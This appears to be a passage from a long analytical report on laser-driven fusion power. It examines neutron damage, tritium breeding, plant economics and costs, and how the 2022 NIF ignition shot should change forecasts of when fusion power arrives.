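General Atomics, which makes targets for Livermore, had already tested injection with gas guns when *How Inertial Fusion Energy Works* appeared. The page described the accuracy needed as apparently consistent with existing technology. In Laser Focus World's *The race for laser-driven fusion energy heats up*, Arianna Gleason of SLAC is less confident, putting delivering fuel and hitting it at a high rate at "a very low technology readiness level". The two assessments are compatible, because a gas gun can show that a target flies straight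 without showing that the fuel arrives intact in a hot chamber full of vapour or that the laser hits it accurately enough for ignition.

### Neutron damage

Neutrons pass through the surface of a wall and knock atoms out of place inside it, which gradually makes metal brittle and darkens glass. NIF's ignition shots provide little evidence about how long a plant's materials would last. *Igniting the future*, from the Polish plasma research institute IFPiLM, gives a yield of 4.1 MJ for the November 2024 shot. With that figure included, the ten ignitions up to October 2025 released about 42 MJ in total, a sixth of what the reference plant would release in one shot. Even so, NIF needs extra protection for some of its equipment.

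A thick layer of molten salt would absorb many of the neutrons, and Campbell says the wall behind it could last as long as the plant. The salt can't cover the final optics, because they need a clear path to the target. Designers can move the optics farther away or make them easy to replace, but Ma still says a plant needs long-lived, radiation-resistant materials.

### Breeding tritium

The reference plant would burn about 380 grams of tritium a day and have to breed all of it from lithium. Each fusion reaction uses up one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, which can make one new tritium nucleus if it strikes lithium. Some neutrons always escape or strike something else, so the plant also needs reactions that multiply them. In one of these, a fast neutron strikes lithium-7, the most common form of the metal, making a tritium nucleus and freeing another neutron.

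Campbell says a plant must make about 1.1 tritium nuclei for each one it burns. The margin covers losses, radioactive decay and fuel to start up other plants. He gives a ratio of 1.17 for a molten-salt plant generating a gigawatt of electricity, but NIF can't test that design figure because it has no lithium blanket. Laser fusion has an advantage in recycling tritium. If a target burns 30% of its fuel, the plant has to recover and recycle only the other 70%. With a lower burn fraction, it would have to recycle more tritium for the same power.

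### Known routes, untested together

Supporters of laser fusion regard all this as engineering work that now needs funding. Campbell's example of chip-printing machines supports this view, since they already combine a fast-firing laser, moving targets and a dirty chamber in a commercial product. In April 2026 Inertia Enterprises (2026), a company planning a laser power plant, announced agreements with Livermore after raising $450 million. The partners will develop laser diodes, optical materials and a possible beamline, design a high-gain target, and find a way to make targets quickly. The company also licensed nearly 200 of the laboratory's patents.

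*How Inertial Fusion Energy Works* makes the related argument that engineers can develop each part of a laser plant separately, often more cheaply than a complete facility. But it adds that the parts must eventually work together. This is the sceptics' strongest point, because solving one problem can make another worse. Molten salt protects the wall but puts vapour in the path of the beams, and a hohlraum shields the fuel but adds debris. Separate tests can't show whether one design meets all these demands at once.

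The sceptics' other objection is that yields vary widely from shot to shot near the ignition threshold. Brian Haines, who helped design the 2025 shot with windows in the hohlraum, says in Qubit that the slightest disturbance or loss of energy can prevent ignition. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) calls ignition "a repeatable achievement", meaning that the team can ignite targets again. This is a much weaker claim than saying that nearly every target will ignite.

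A plant could tolerate some failures, though. The molten salt in Campbell's gigawatt design weighs 1,600 tonnes, and a 250 MJ shot would warm it by less than a tenth of a degree, so one failed shot would hardly affect the turbines. The plant's output depends on the average yield. The reference plant's laser uses 250 MW whether or not the targets ignite, so if one target in ten failed completely, the plant would sell 650 MW instead of 750 MW. If one in four failed, sales would drop by a third, to 500 MW.

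NIF's results suggest how much output a plant might lose to ordinary variation between shots. The three shots of the December 2022 design yielded about 2, 3.15 and 3.88 MJ, so their average was 78% of the best. The two unmodified shots with the smooth tungsten profile yielded 5.0 and 8.6 MJ, an average of 79% of the best. With a similar spread, a plant that reached a gain of 100 only on its best shots would sell about 550 MW. These samples are tiny, and inspectors had carefully selected the capsules. A factory making ten targets a second may produce more uniform capsules than today's laboratories, but it couldn't inspect each one as thoroughly.

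### A test that would settle it

NIF could begin to measure the variation now by firing twenty targets from one production batch, without picking the best, and publishing every yield. The results would be more useful for judging a power plant than another record. The twenty shots would use a fifth of the frozen targets that Livermore and Rochester fire in a year, which may explain why a weapons laboratory has not made them a priority.

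The test for the laser is Campbell's "unit cell", a complete beamline. It would have to run at full energy ten times a second for at least a day, which is 864,000 pulses, and then for months without frequent repairs.

Neither test would show whether a chamber can recover in time. That requires igniting two injected targets a tenth of a second apart in the same chamber, because the second would face the conditions left by the first, as every later target in a plant would. A ten-second burst of a hundred targets would be better evidence. Campbell suggests first building a single-shot facility, which could fire hundreds of implosions a year and measure their variation well, but the gaps between shots would be far too long to test how quickly the chamber clears. The decisive experiment needs a megajoule laser that fires ten times a second, so the sceptics' main objection may stand until someone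 has paid for much of a power plant.

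## Crux three: what the electricity would cost

The reference plant meets every energy requirement so far, and each shot leaves 75 MJ of electricity to sell, or about 21 kilowatt-hours (kWh). At a wholesale price of 5 cents per kWh, that electricity sells for $1.04. The owner has to use that money to buy the target, pay back the construction cost, and keep the plant running.

The 5 cents is an assumption, and real prices vary by country and by hour. It equals $50 per megawatt-hour (MWh), the unit most cost studies use.

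### The price of a target

At Jassby's price of more than $10,000 for a NIF target, each kWh from the reference plant would cost at least $480 in targets alone. Even at one dollar each, targets would use up nearly all of the plant's income.

Livermore's planners had much cheaper targets in mind. *How Inertial Fusion Energy Works*, written before NIF achieved ignition, gives a typical price of about 25 cents each at a million targets a day, close to Jassby's limit of 20 cents. At that price, the targets would cost $12 per MWh, or about a quarter of the income.

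That is a 40,000-fold reduction. Livermore argues that it is possible because the materials for a target cost only a few cents. Most of the price comes from equipment and labour, as with other mass-produced goods, so the price per target depends on how many a factory makes.

Gradual improvement of today's methods would not bring the cost of a target down to 25 cents. Manufacturers often find that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Livermore and Rochester make about 100 frozen targets a year, or roughly 1,000 in a decade. One plant running without a break would use 315 million a year, and going from 1,000 to 315 million takes about 18 doublings. If each doubling cut the cost by 20%, a target would still cost about $170. To reach 25 cents, each doubling would have to cut it by 44%.

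Cheap targets therefore depend on a new way of making them, and the price of today's hand-assembled targets is a poor guide to what mass-produced ones would cost. The National Academies similarly warned in their 2013 assessment of inertial fusion energy that target cost has a major effect on a plant's economics, and that mass production would be a very large extrapolation from research practice.

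A bigger explosion would make the target's price less critical. At the same efficiencies, each shot from a 10 MJ laser with a target gain of 100 would earn about $4, so the owner could afford a dollar per target. But the owner would also have to pay for a laser four times as large.

### From construction cost to price

The usual measure is the levelised cost of electricity, which is a plant's yearly cost divided by the electricity it delivers in a year. Construction happens once, so analysts convert it into a yearly charge, much like a mortgage payment. Woodruff, Durham and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard*, give the standard formula:

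yearly charge = construction cost × *r*(1 + *r*)ᵀ ÷ [(1 + *r*)ᵀ − 1]

Here *r* is the rate of return that lenders and investors require, and *T* is the number of years the plant takes to repay them. At 7% over 30 years, the yearly charge is 8.1% of the construction cost.

*Too cheap to meter?* (Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent survey of the other inputs, with 590 data points from 56 fusion cost studies published between 1975 and 2024. It simulates 10,000 cases for each type of plant, drawing construction and upkeep costs from the published range. Electricity from the tenth inertial fusion plant of its kind averaged $110.3 per MWh in 2018 dollars, slightly below the $114.6 for magnetic fusion.

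The calculation below applies their inputs for inertial plants to the reference plant: six years of construction, a 30-year life, a 7% return, and a capacity factor of 0.76, so the plant delivers 76% of what it could if it never stopped. It also assumes a construction cost of $5,000 per kilowatt of net capacity, close to the average that their result implies. The plant would then cost $3.75 billion, and interest during construction would add about 21%.

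| | Per shot | Per MWh | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction, with interest | $1.53 | $73.5 | Designs for plants that nobody has built |
| Fixed upkeep, including the target factory | $0.41 | $19.5 | The same kind of designs |
| Variable upkeep | $0.31 | $14.9 | The same, with inconsistent accounting |
| Fuel | $0.02 | $1.1 | Assumes the plant breeds its own tritium |
| **Total cost** | **$2.27** | **$109** | |
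| **Income at 5 cents per kWh** | **$1.04** | **$50** | Assumed price |

The plant passes every energy test but loses $1.23 on each shot. If nothing else changed, construction would have to cost less than $1,000 per kilowatt for the plant to cover its costs. The lowest estimate in the Berlin survey for an inertial plant is $1,718 per kilowatt.

Target prices matter less in this table than the public argument about them might suggest, because this plant would be far from breaking even if its targets were free. Fixed upkeep for the surveyed designs is estimated at around $130 per kilowatt a year, twice the figure for fission plants, and Böhnlein and colleagues attribute much of that to the target factory. The extra upkeep comes to 20 cents a shot, about what Jassby and Livermore thought a target should cost.

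Several of the older studies counted all upkeep as variable, so adding fixed and variable upkeep may count some costs twice. Even without any variable upkeep, the total would still be $94.

Hardly any of these inputs are measurements. The main exception is the 40% conversion of heat to electricity, which coal plants already achieve. The 7% return is a convention that analysts also use for other power plants. Target gain, laser efficiency, construction cost, target price, capacity factor and plant life are design assumptions, and NIF's shots have provided data on only the first two.

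### Availability and component life

A plant's owners still have to repay their lenders when the plant is idle. Published capacity factors for inertial plants range from 0.50 to 0.92, and Böhnlein and colleagues describe them as design targets. With all other inputs held fixed, the reference plant's electricity costs $157 per MWh at 0.50 and $93 at 0.92. Fission plants typically reach 0.80 to 0.90, but inertial plants would also have to replace parts exposed to ten fusion explosions a second.

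The life of those parts affects the price partly because replacing them stops the plant. If installing a new chamber wall takes three months, the plant is shut 6% of the time with a wall that lasts four years, and 20% of the time with one that lasts a single year. LIFE (Laser Inertial Fusion Energy), Livermore's earlier power plant design, tried to limit this downtime through modular construction. Other designers would run several smaller fusion chambers, so that the rest could keep generating while crews repaired one.

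The owner also has to buy the new parts. Suppose a set of final optics costs $100 million. If it survives a billion shots, or a little over three years of continuous firing, it adds 10 cents to the cost of each shot. If it survives only 100 million, it adds a dollar, about as much as the shot earns.

Nobody knows which of these cases is closer to the truth, because researchers have tested materials for a fusion plant only in simulations and small experiments. The Berlin survey leaves out the costs of waste and decommissioning. It also leaves out replacement costs, partly to avoid counting them twice, and the first load of tritium, which one study puts at 200 grams. At the highest price Böhnlein and colleagues cite, $2 billion a kilogram, that tritium would add $400 million to the cost of the plant. All these omissions make the $110 figure lower than it should be.

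### What the estimates rest on

LIFE was the most detailed American attempt to design and cost a laser power plant. Livermore started it in 2008, expecting NIF to achieve ignition soon. The design was meant to solve the problems of the laser, chamber and fuel supply together, using available materials. NIF missed its 2012 deadline for ignition, and in 2013 the laboratory dropped LIFE to concentrate on ignition. The obstacle was target physics, which the 2022 shot removed, but LIFE's cost estimates have still not been tested.

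Woodruff and colleagues also point out that LIFE and other early studies each kept their accounts differently, so readers can't easily tell whether one design is cheaper than another or just leaves out more costs. The costing standard they are extending uses the same list of accounts for every plant, from buildings to insurance. Only one main entry changes with the type of machine: magnets for a tokamak, lasers for a laser plant, and pulsed-power equipment for machines like Pacific Fusion's.

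That common list should make future claims easier to check, but it doesn't yet settle what a laser plant would cost. The working group is still developing the laser and target accounts, and it has priced only some of the safety hazards. Data on laser plants are also thin, since 88 of the 99 construction costs in the Berlin survey are for magnetic machines.

Woodruff and colleagues cite an error range for early cost estimates in any industry. It can run from 50% below to 100% above the stated cost, and is supposed to hold only 80% of the time. Applying it to the reference plant's $5,000 per kilowatt gives an electricity price of $72 to $183 per MWh. The published costs of inertial plants vary about as much, from $1,718 to $9,122 per kilowatt.

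Cost estimates for fusion plants are more likely to be too low than too high. The United States cancelled the National Compact Stellarator Experiment, a fusion project, after its costs rose far above estimates that outside experts had checked. Later reviews found that planners had badly underestimated the difficulty of making its unusual parts. Woodruff and colleagues describe a growing practice, led by Britain's fusion programme, of raising new estimates according to how far comparable projects overran. Since no fusion power plant exists, analysts have to use fission plants, space missions and large scientific machines for comparison.

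### How fast costs might fall

The Berlin average is for a tenth plant, so it already includes savings from building the first nine. Ten plants are 3.3 doublings of the first, and the formula is:

cost of tenth plant = cost of first plant × (1 − learning rate)^3.3

where the learning rate is the share of the cost saved at each doubling. Böhnlein and colleagues found no published cost for a first inertial plant. They took the average for a first magnetic plant, $12,592 per kilowatt, and added 30% because laser fusion is less mature. This gives about $16,400, and getting from there to the published costs of a tenth plant takes an average learning rate of 30%.

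That rate would be extraordinary for a power station. Fission's learning rates have ranged from 2 to 15%, and some programmes became more expensive over time. Developments Today's *A new warning for fusion’s future economics* gives about 23% for solar modules and 20% for lithium-ion batteries, both of which are mass-produced.

A group at ETH Zurich has tried to estimate a realistic learning rate, also called an experience rate (ER), for fusion. IET's *Fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost* quotes the first author, Lingxi Tang, on "a large discrepancy between previous ER assumptions and a sensible ER range". Böhnlein and colleagues report that the group considered 8 to 20% feasible, while press reports give 2 to 8%. The lower range fits Tang's remark better, since many earlier assumptions would fall well inside the higher one.

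The table applies these rates to the reference plant, assuming the first plant costs $16,400 per kilowatt and upkeep stays the same.

| Learning rate | Construction cost of tenth plant, per kilowatt | Electricity price per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $5,000 | $109 |
| 20% | $7,800 | $150 |
| 8% | $12,400 | $218 |
| 2% | $15,300 | $261 |

The starting cost is a weak point because it is a guess based on tokamaks. At $16,400 per kilowatt, the first plant's electricity would cost $276 per MWh. Woodruff and colleagues summarise industry estimates of $150 to $200 per MWh for the first commercial fusion plants and $60 to $100 for later ones, after substantial learning. If the first plant is cheaper, the cost can reach $100 with a much lower learning rate. But even the lowest industry estimate, $60, is above the $50 per MWh that the reference plant earns.

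### The case for cheap lasers

Supporters of laser fusion have a good answer to the comparison with fission. A fission plant is one large construction project, whereas a laser plant would contain many copies of the same beamline. If the reference plant used 2,500 lasers of 1 kJ each, cumulative laser production would double 11 times before the first plant was finished. At a learning rate of only 10%, the last laser would cost 30% as much as the first.

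According to EE Power's *With steady progress, fusion tech inches closer to feasibility*, Livermore and Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Laser Technology announced a joint programme in December 2025 to design fusion lasers that factories could make. Pacific Fusion likewise plans to use mass-produced electrical components in its pulsed-power machine. Alexander and colleagues claim that the company's Demonstration System will cost a tenth as much to build as NIF. They leave the economics of a power plant to later papers. The Demonstration System is designed for single shots, so it doesn't need a plant's chamber, target factory or turbines.

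Those other parts limit how much cheap lasers can help. If lasers made up half the construction cost and their price fell by 70%, the plant would cost 35% less to build. The reference plant's electricity would then cost $83 per MWh, provided the $5,000 per kilowatt figure isn't already based on mass-produced lasers. It may well be, since the published designs generally describe mature plants.

Sceptics expect the rest of the plant to be expensive. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Fusion Power* argues that a fusion reactor must be larger and cost more than a fission reactor of the same output, because a hot plasma is less dense than solid fuel. This argument is weak for laser fusion, whose compressed fuel is far denser than any solid. The association's point about neutrons is stronger, because fusion neutrons carry about seven times as much energy as fission neutrons.

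### Whether buyers would pay more

Cheaper financing would lower the cost of electricity more than most engineering improvements would. With government backing and a required return of 3%, the reference plant's electricity would cost about $77 per MWh. The plant would cost the same to build, but taxpayers would bear much of the financial risk.

The remaining hope is that buyers would pay extra for steady, low-carbon power. Solar panels and wind turbines depend on the weather, so a grid that relies on them needs storage or other plants to fill the gaps. Woodruff and colleagues cite modelling from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which fusion captures a large share of world electricity if climate policies are strict and plants cost a few thousand dollars per kilowatt and rarely break down. At higher costs, fusion's share is much smaller.

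The reference plant's $5,000 is near that range, but the cost of the tenth plant would be well outside it at a learning rate of 8%. In modelling for Europe on the MIT Climate Portal, fusion similarly grows between 2050 and 2070, mostly by replacing old wind farms, as the cost of wind power falls more slowly than that of solar.

Böhnlein and colleagues doubt that fusion will be able to compete on cost. Their $110 figure is similar to the cost of electricity from current fission plants, which they say already can't compete with renewables and batteries. They also cite a study of the future US grid in which fusion would have to be cheaper than fission to be used. DIW Berlin goes further and says that research funding should no longer focus on fusion as a source of energy. Its report is not independent of the cost survey, because Christian von Hirschhausen worked on both.

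A laser plant would also struggle to justify its higher price by selling only when power is scarce. About two-thirds of its cost is construction, which the owner has to pay for whether or not the plant runs. Switching it off when solar power is plentiful would save some targets and a little upkeep, but sales from the remaining hours would have to cover the full construction cost. If the plant ran for half the time the Berlin survey assumes, the price of its electricity would rise from $109 to about $200 per MWh.

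## Crux four: what the milestone said about time to power

The cost estimates are for a tenth plant and give no date for the first. Ignition is the only stage of laser fusion whose outcome we can compare with earlier forecasts, so that comparison is a reasonable place to start when estimating dates for the remaining stages.

### Early estimates of the energy needed

In June 1960, before anyone had announced a working laser, John Nuckolls, a weapons designer at Livermore, made a good estimate of the energy and power needed for fusion. He recalls using the laboratory's bomb-design codes to simulate compressing a milligram of deuterium and tritium with X-rays from a source other than an atomic bomb (Nuckolls 2007, *Contributions to the Genesis and Progress of ICF*). He calculated that about 3 MJ delivered at a few hundred trillion watts would be enough, and that the fuel would release 50 MJ.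 NIF passed breakeven in 2022 with 2.05 MJ at 440 trillion watts. Less realistically, his calculation had two-thirds of the fuel burning, and the metal shell around it was too thin to survive the ripples that grow during an implosion.

The estimates then became less accurate. According to McCrory (2009), in *Lasers and Inertial Confinement Fusion in the United States*, Livermore's Ray Kidder calculated in 1961 that ignition would need a laser of more than 100 kJ. In 1972 Nuckolls and three colleagues predicted in *Nature* that less than 1 kJ would be enough. The company KMS told its shareholders to expect breakeven by 31 December 1973. The shot that achieved breakeven came almost 49 years after that date and used 2,000 times the energy predicted in the *Nature* paper.

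The estimates could fall so far because they depended on how tightly a laser could squeeze the fuel. A good burn needs a certain areal density, so denser fuel can form a smaller sphere. The sphere's mass, and with it the energy needed, then falls with the square of the density:

energy needed ∝ 1 ÷ density²

Compressing the fuel a thousandfold therefore cuts the energy needed by a factor of nearly a million, as Nuckolls points out. Physicists in the early 1970s envisioned compressions of up to 10,000 times liquid density, but NIF reaches 1,000 to 2,000. By this formula, the difference raises the energy needed by a factor of 25 to 100. Uneven implosions and energy losses between the laser and the fuel can explain the rest. In one scaling formula for laser-driven pellets, halving the efficiency raises the laser energy needed for a given gain tenfold.

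NIF's size came from a later estimate. In 1990, experiments with hotter hohlraums on Livermore's Nova laser suggested that 1 to 2 MJ would be enough, instead of the 5 to 10 MJ the laboratory had been planning for.

### The 2012 deadline and the 2015 review

McCrory, who directed the University of Rochester's laser laboratory, told a symposium at Livermore in May 2009 that the field was ready to demonstrate ignition. The first attempt was due in fiscal year 2010. *The long road to ignition* (Harris, 2017) reports that computer models put the threshold at about 1.7 MJ. NIF could deliver 1.8 MJ. The formal ignition campaign ended in September 2012 without achieving ignition.

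Physicists later worked out much of what had gone wrong. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) reproduces part of a 2016 analysis of a shot from March 2012. In simulation, a flawless implosion produced 3.3 × 10¹⁶ neutrons, or about 93 kJ. Taken separately, the thin membrane that held the capsule in place cut that yield by a factor of 15, uneven X-rays by a factor of 8, and surface roughness by a factor of 5. A three-dimensional simulation of all the flaws together gave a yield about 50 times lower than the flawless one, close to the 1.2 kJ that NIF measured. Better workmanship alone could not have brought that design to breakeven, because even the flawless implosion fell far short of it.

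When the campaign ended, the NNSA promised to review progress three years later, and it eventually asked twenty experts to conduct the review (*DOE/NNSA Releases Two Important Reports and Status and Plans for Inertial Fusion* (2016)). In their report, published in May 2016, they said the question was whether NIF could reach ignition in its current configuration, not when. Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility May Never Ignite, DOE Admits* (2016) quotes them as finding "no known configuration, specific target design, or approach that will guarantee ignition". They blamed computer codes that left out necessary physics and managers who had worked around problems instead of trying to understand them. The NNSA's new goal for 2020 was only to determine whether ignition at NIF was possible.

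Stephen Bodner, a former head of laser fusion at the US Naval Research Laboratory, told Physics Today that the review confirmed his 1995 prediction that plasma instabilities and magnetic fields would prevent the symmetrical implosions ignition needs. The magazine's *NIF quest hobbled from the start* described the chances of ignition at NIF or any other laser facility as "dwindling".

The reviewers' judgement has held up better than Bodner's. They had good grounds for doubt and declined to give a date. Their caveat about the current configuration proved apt, because the December 2022 shot used more than NIF's design energy of 1.8 MJ. But the August 2021 shot had already ignited its fuel, in the Lawson sense, with 1.89 MJ, close to the design energy. Bodner had treated the instabilities as a permanent barrier, but NIF's physicists reduced them one at a time. Harris reports that by 2017 Hurricane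 was hopeful because he could see problems he had a chance of fixing.

| Forecast made | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | About 3 MJ of X-ray energy ignites a milligram of fuel | NIF passed breakeven with 2.05 MJ of laser light and 0.22 milligrams |
| 1961 | More than 100 kJ of laser light | Correct as a minimum, but 20 times too low as an estimate |
| 1972 | Less than 1 kJ of laser light | At least 2,000 times too low |
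| 1973 | Breakeven by the end of the year | 49 years late |
| 2009 | First attempt in fiscal year 2010, with a 2012 deadline | Ten years late |
| 2016 | Unclear whether NIF can ignite at all | It did, six years later |

Warren Garbett, a British weapons physicist who sat on review panels for this research, told Harris that laboratories had often built lasers expecting ignition and then discovered more physics. Each forecast went well beyond the experiments of its time, so forecasters had to rely on simulations.

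### The forecast made before the December shot

In November 2022, Livermore's modellers had to extrapolate much less far. The new design was close to the one used in August 2021, and the disappointing repeats of that shot had shown how much the yield varied when something went wrong.

The modellers turned this variation into a probability. They first ran about 30,000 simulations of the August 2021 design, varying eight inputs such as the timing of the shock waves and the amount of capsule material that mixed into the fuel. They then needed about a million runs, far too many for the full simulation, so they trained a neural network to imitate it. They used the network to work backwards from each shot's measurements to the flaws that would have produced them, which gave them a statistical picture of what tends to go wrong at NIF.

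They then had to apply the same flaws to a design that nobody had fired successfully. Kustowski and colleagues say they might have had only two weeks for such a forecast, so they ran a few dozen new simulations at carefully chosen points and used them to adjust the network, a technique called transfer learning. Finally, they counted how often the new design, given typical flaws, released more energy than the laser delivered.

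Accounts differ on the odds predicted for the shot. LLNL, the Livermore laboratory, gives 50.2% and says the team finished the analysis in late November and showed it to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot. Kustowski and colleagues give 48%. Kruse, Kur and colleagues, in *Predicting N221204 observables from an ensemble of N210808 simulations*, give approximately 50%, and LLNL's *Star Power* (2023) has "slightly better than 50-50". The abstract of a talk at Imperial College London gives around 50% and dates the prediction to a week before the shot.

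The abstract of a 2025 *Science* paper by Spears, Brandon and colleagues, *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning*, gives a higher number, stating that the model put the probability of ignition above 70% "prior to the experiment". Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* gives the exact figure as 74%, but also reports, from an interview with co-author Kelli Humbird, that later changes to the model's physics had raised its prediction from 50% to 70%.

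The figure fixed beforehand was therefore about 50%. The accounts from 2023 agree on it, and Gizmodo's report explains where the higher number came from. An improved model produced the 74% after its makers knew the shot's result. It may well be the better estimate of how good the design was, but it can't count as a forecast. Treating it as one would give the model about one and a half times as much credit for the successful shot, measured by likelihood, as the 50% figure does.

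An even chance is also a weaker prediction than the coverage implied. FedScoop's headline was *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment*, but the model had rated failure just as likely. The more important result was the increase from the August 2021 design, whose chance LLNL puts at 17.3% and Kustowski and colleagues put at 7%. The model also predicted a range of yields, and the measured 3.15 MJ fell within the middle half of that range.

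Humbird herself said that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model." Kustowski and colleagues count the later shots of the same design as validation, but there were few of them. Of the first three shots, including the one in December, two clearly passed breakeven and one landed close to it. Coin tosses would do at least that well half the time. By November 2023 the group had forecasts for three designs that NIF had not yet fired, with chances of ignition between 74 and 93%. For the least predictable of these, the middle half of the expected yields ran from 1.9 to 8.6 MJ, so a single shot could hardly prove the forecast wrong. NIF makes roughly ten to two dozen ignition attempts a year, so if Livermore published its probability before each one, outsiders could judge the model within a few years.

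Modellers can't yet use this method to predict anything about a power plant. It worked because they had several shots of nearly the same design to learn from. Nobody has fired a target with a gain of 100, or ignited two injected targets in a row, so modellers have no record of failures to help them estimate the next result.

### How far one success should move a forecast

A forecast for laser power can still be broken into conditions that all have to hold. Suppose that in early December 2022 someone gave the target physics a 0.5 chance of working. If it did, they gave engineers a 0.3 chance of building a suitable laser and mass-producing the targets. If that worked too, they gave the electricity a 0.3 chance of being cheap enough to sell. These numbers are only illustrative. The chance of the whole is

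0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045, or 4.5%

If the shot settles the physics, the first factor becomes 1 and the forecast doubles to 9%, so a laser power industry is still unlikely.

The size of the increase depends entirely on how doubtful the first condition was.

| Chance given to the physics beforehand | Whole chain before | Whole chain after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 9% | 10 times |
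| 0.5 | 4.5% | 9% | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 8.1% | 9% | 1.1 times |

Someone who shared Bodner's view in 2016 should have changed their mind a great deal by the end of 2022. Matthew Zepf had little reason to change his, because he had thought since August 2021 that a gain of one was only a matter of time. Both could end up at the same 9%, because how much a milestone surprises people doesn't indicate how much work remains.

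It is tempting to use Livermore's 50% as the first factor, but that number was the chance for a single shot. A consistent forecaster's estimate before a shot has to equal the average of the estimates they would hold after a success and after a failure, weighted by the chance of each:

estimate before = ½ × 9% + ½ × estimate after a failure

This equals 4.5% only if a failure would have reduced the estimate to zero. Nobody would have given up on laser fusion after one failed shot, and the team had carried on after its disappointing shot in September. If a failure would have left the estimate at 7%, the estimate beforehand was 8%, and the success should have raised it by only an eighth. Much of the real news had come sixteen months earlier, when the fuel first met the Lawson criterion for ignition.

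Doubling the forecast also assumes that the shot settled all the physics a plant needs. The shot showed that a target gain of 1.5 is possible, but the reference plant needs 100. Suppose the original 0.5 combined a 0.7 chance of breakeven with a 0.7 chance of high gain given breakeven. The shot settles only breakeven, so the forecast rises from 4.4% to 6.3%.

One objection to this forecast is that the stages aren't independent. If fusion targets turn out to tolerate small flaws, both ignition and mass production become easier, so success at one stage should raise the estimated chance of success at the next. Suppose it is equally likely that targets tolerate flaws and that they don't. If they do, the physics has a 0.8 chance of success and the engineering 0.45. If they don't, the chances are 0.2 and 0.15. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.3, but success in the physics makes it more likely that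 targets tolerate flaws, which raises the engineering chance to 0.39. The forecast then rises from 5.9% to 11.7%.

That is higher than before, but it is still a doubling. If a laser plant can't exist without the physics, learning that the physics works divides the forecast by the probability we had given it of working. A connection between the stages changes only the starting forecast. The connection may also be weak here, because NIF's best shots used capsules that inspectors had picked out over months, which is nearly the opposite of making a million cheap ones a day.

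The other objection is that a success improves the odds of the later stages by bringing in money and talented people. Livermore's history supports this, since the laboratory gave up its LIFE power plant design in 2013 after missing ignition. If new money raised both of the later chances from 0.3 to 0.4, the 9% would become 16%, a bigger change than most of the adjustments above. But someone who already expected investors to respond to ignition had included this effect in the original 0.3. The money should change their forecast only if the amount differs from what they expected.

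The example concerns lasers alone, so the effect on fusion power in general is smaller. If magnetic machines had an independent 20% chance of succeeding, doubling the laser route's chance from 4.5% to 9% would raise the chance that at least one route works from 23.6% to 27.2%.

These percentages don't give a date for the first power plant. A milestone brings that date forward only if the rest of the work couldn't proceed without it, and by no more than the time by which it came early. Anyone who had expected breakeven in 2025 could reasonably have moved their date for the first plant up by two or three years. But the shot came ten years after the 2012 deadline, so a plan that depended on ignition by then was already a decade behind.

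### What changed after December 2022

Official dates for fusion power hardly changed after the shot. The Department of Energy's fusion roadmap of October 2025 still targets the 2030s for private companies to scale up, much as the ten-year goal did before the shot. Jassby forecast more than half a century both before and after it, and Budil said a "few decades" without giving a date.

Earlier official dates are a reason for caution. Stephen Dean, president of the non-profit Fusion Power Associates, told Physics Today that in 1980 the government's magnetic fusion programme had a deadline of 2000 for building a working power plant. The official target was therefore 20 years away in 1980 and ten years away in 2022. If the gap kept shrinking at that rate, it would reach zero in 2064, but two goals set by different governments don't make a trend.

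Public money for laser fusion energy did increase, from very little. In December 2023 the Department of Energy announced $42 million over up to four years for three research hubs, led by Livermore, Colorado State University and the University of Rochester. That is about $10 million a year, up from the $3 million requested for fiscal year 2023 but less than 2% of the weapons programme's $580 million. The department had held a workshop on research needs for inertial fusion energy in June 2022, so some of this was under way before the shot. In May 2023 it also awarded $46 million to eight fusion companies, two of which, Focused Energy and Xcimer, use lasers, but it had opened the competition for that money in September 2022, before the shot.

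Livermore's work became more practical in October 2023, when, according to Kustowski and colleagues, the laboratory began a three-year project on targets for power plants. Researchers start from the gain a plant needs and work out how uniform the targets must be to reach it. The forecasting model for NIF suits this task because it lets designers account for the spread of yields.

Private investment changed more. The same slides cite a 2023 industry survey that found about $300 million in total investment in inertial fusion energy. Inertia Enterprises alone had raised $450 million by early 2026, and one of its founders is Annie Kritcher, who led the design of the December 2022 shot. This is the clearest case of the success attracting money and talent, but the shot may not have caused the whole increase. Investors had put nearly $3 billion into fusion of all kinds in the year before the shot,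 and Focused Energy, Marvel and Xcimer already existed when it took place.

Pacific Fusion, which started in 2023, has turned the result into a schedule. It aims to reach a facility gain of one by 2030 with its Demonstration System. In October 2024 it announced more than $900 million from investors, who release the money in stages as the company meets agreed milestones. This staged funding resembles the chain of conditions, since each payment depends on settling the next doubt.

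The machine is built for single shots, so meeting the 2030 date would still leave the firing rate, the chamber and the cost of targets unsettled. The date also relies on simulations that extrapolate beyond existing experiments, as the 2009 forecasts for NIF did. If it slipped by as much as NIF's deadline did, the milestone would arrive in 2040.

### What followed other first demonstrations

Supporters of fusion can point to nuclear fission, which went from first demonstration to power station in about twelve years. On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's group at the University of Chicago started the first reactor, a pile of graphite blocks and uranium that ran at about half a watt. In 1951 an experimental reactor in Idaho lit four light bulbs. In June 1954 a 5 MW plant at Obninsk, near Moscow, began supplying a grid. Britain opened the much larger Calder Hall station in 1956, and Shippingport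 in Pennsylvania, the first full-scale American plant built for electricity, started up on 2 December 1957.

If laser fusion followed the same timetable from December 2022, it would power its first light bulbs in late 2031, supply a grid in mid-2034 and have a full-scale plant at the end of 2037. These dates are close to the official goal, but the pile had already demonstrated far more of what a power station needs than the NIF shot did.

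Fermi's pile needed no driver because the reaction kept itself going once each round of fissions caused slightly more than one further round. The operators controlled the power by moving rods in and out, and held it to half a watt because the pile had no shielding or cooling. By early 1945 a graphite reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, was running on the same principle at 250 MW, 500 million times the power of the pile. Laser fusion needs a smaller increase in average power, a factor of 25 million starting from one record shot a day, but the reference plant would have to restart the reaction ten times a second, with a new target and 25 MJ of electricity each time.

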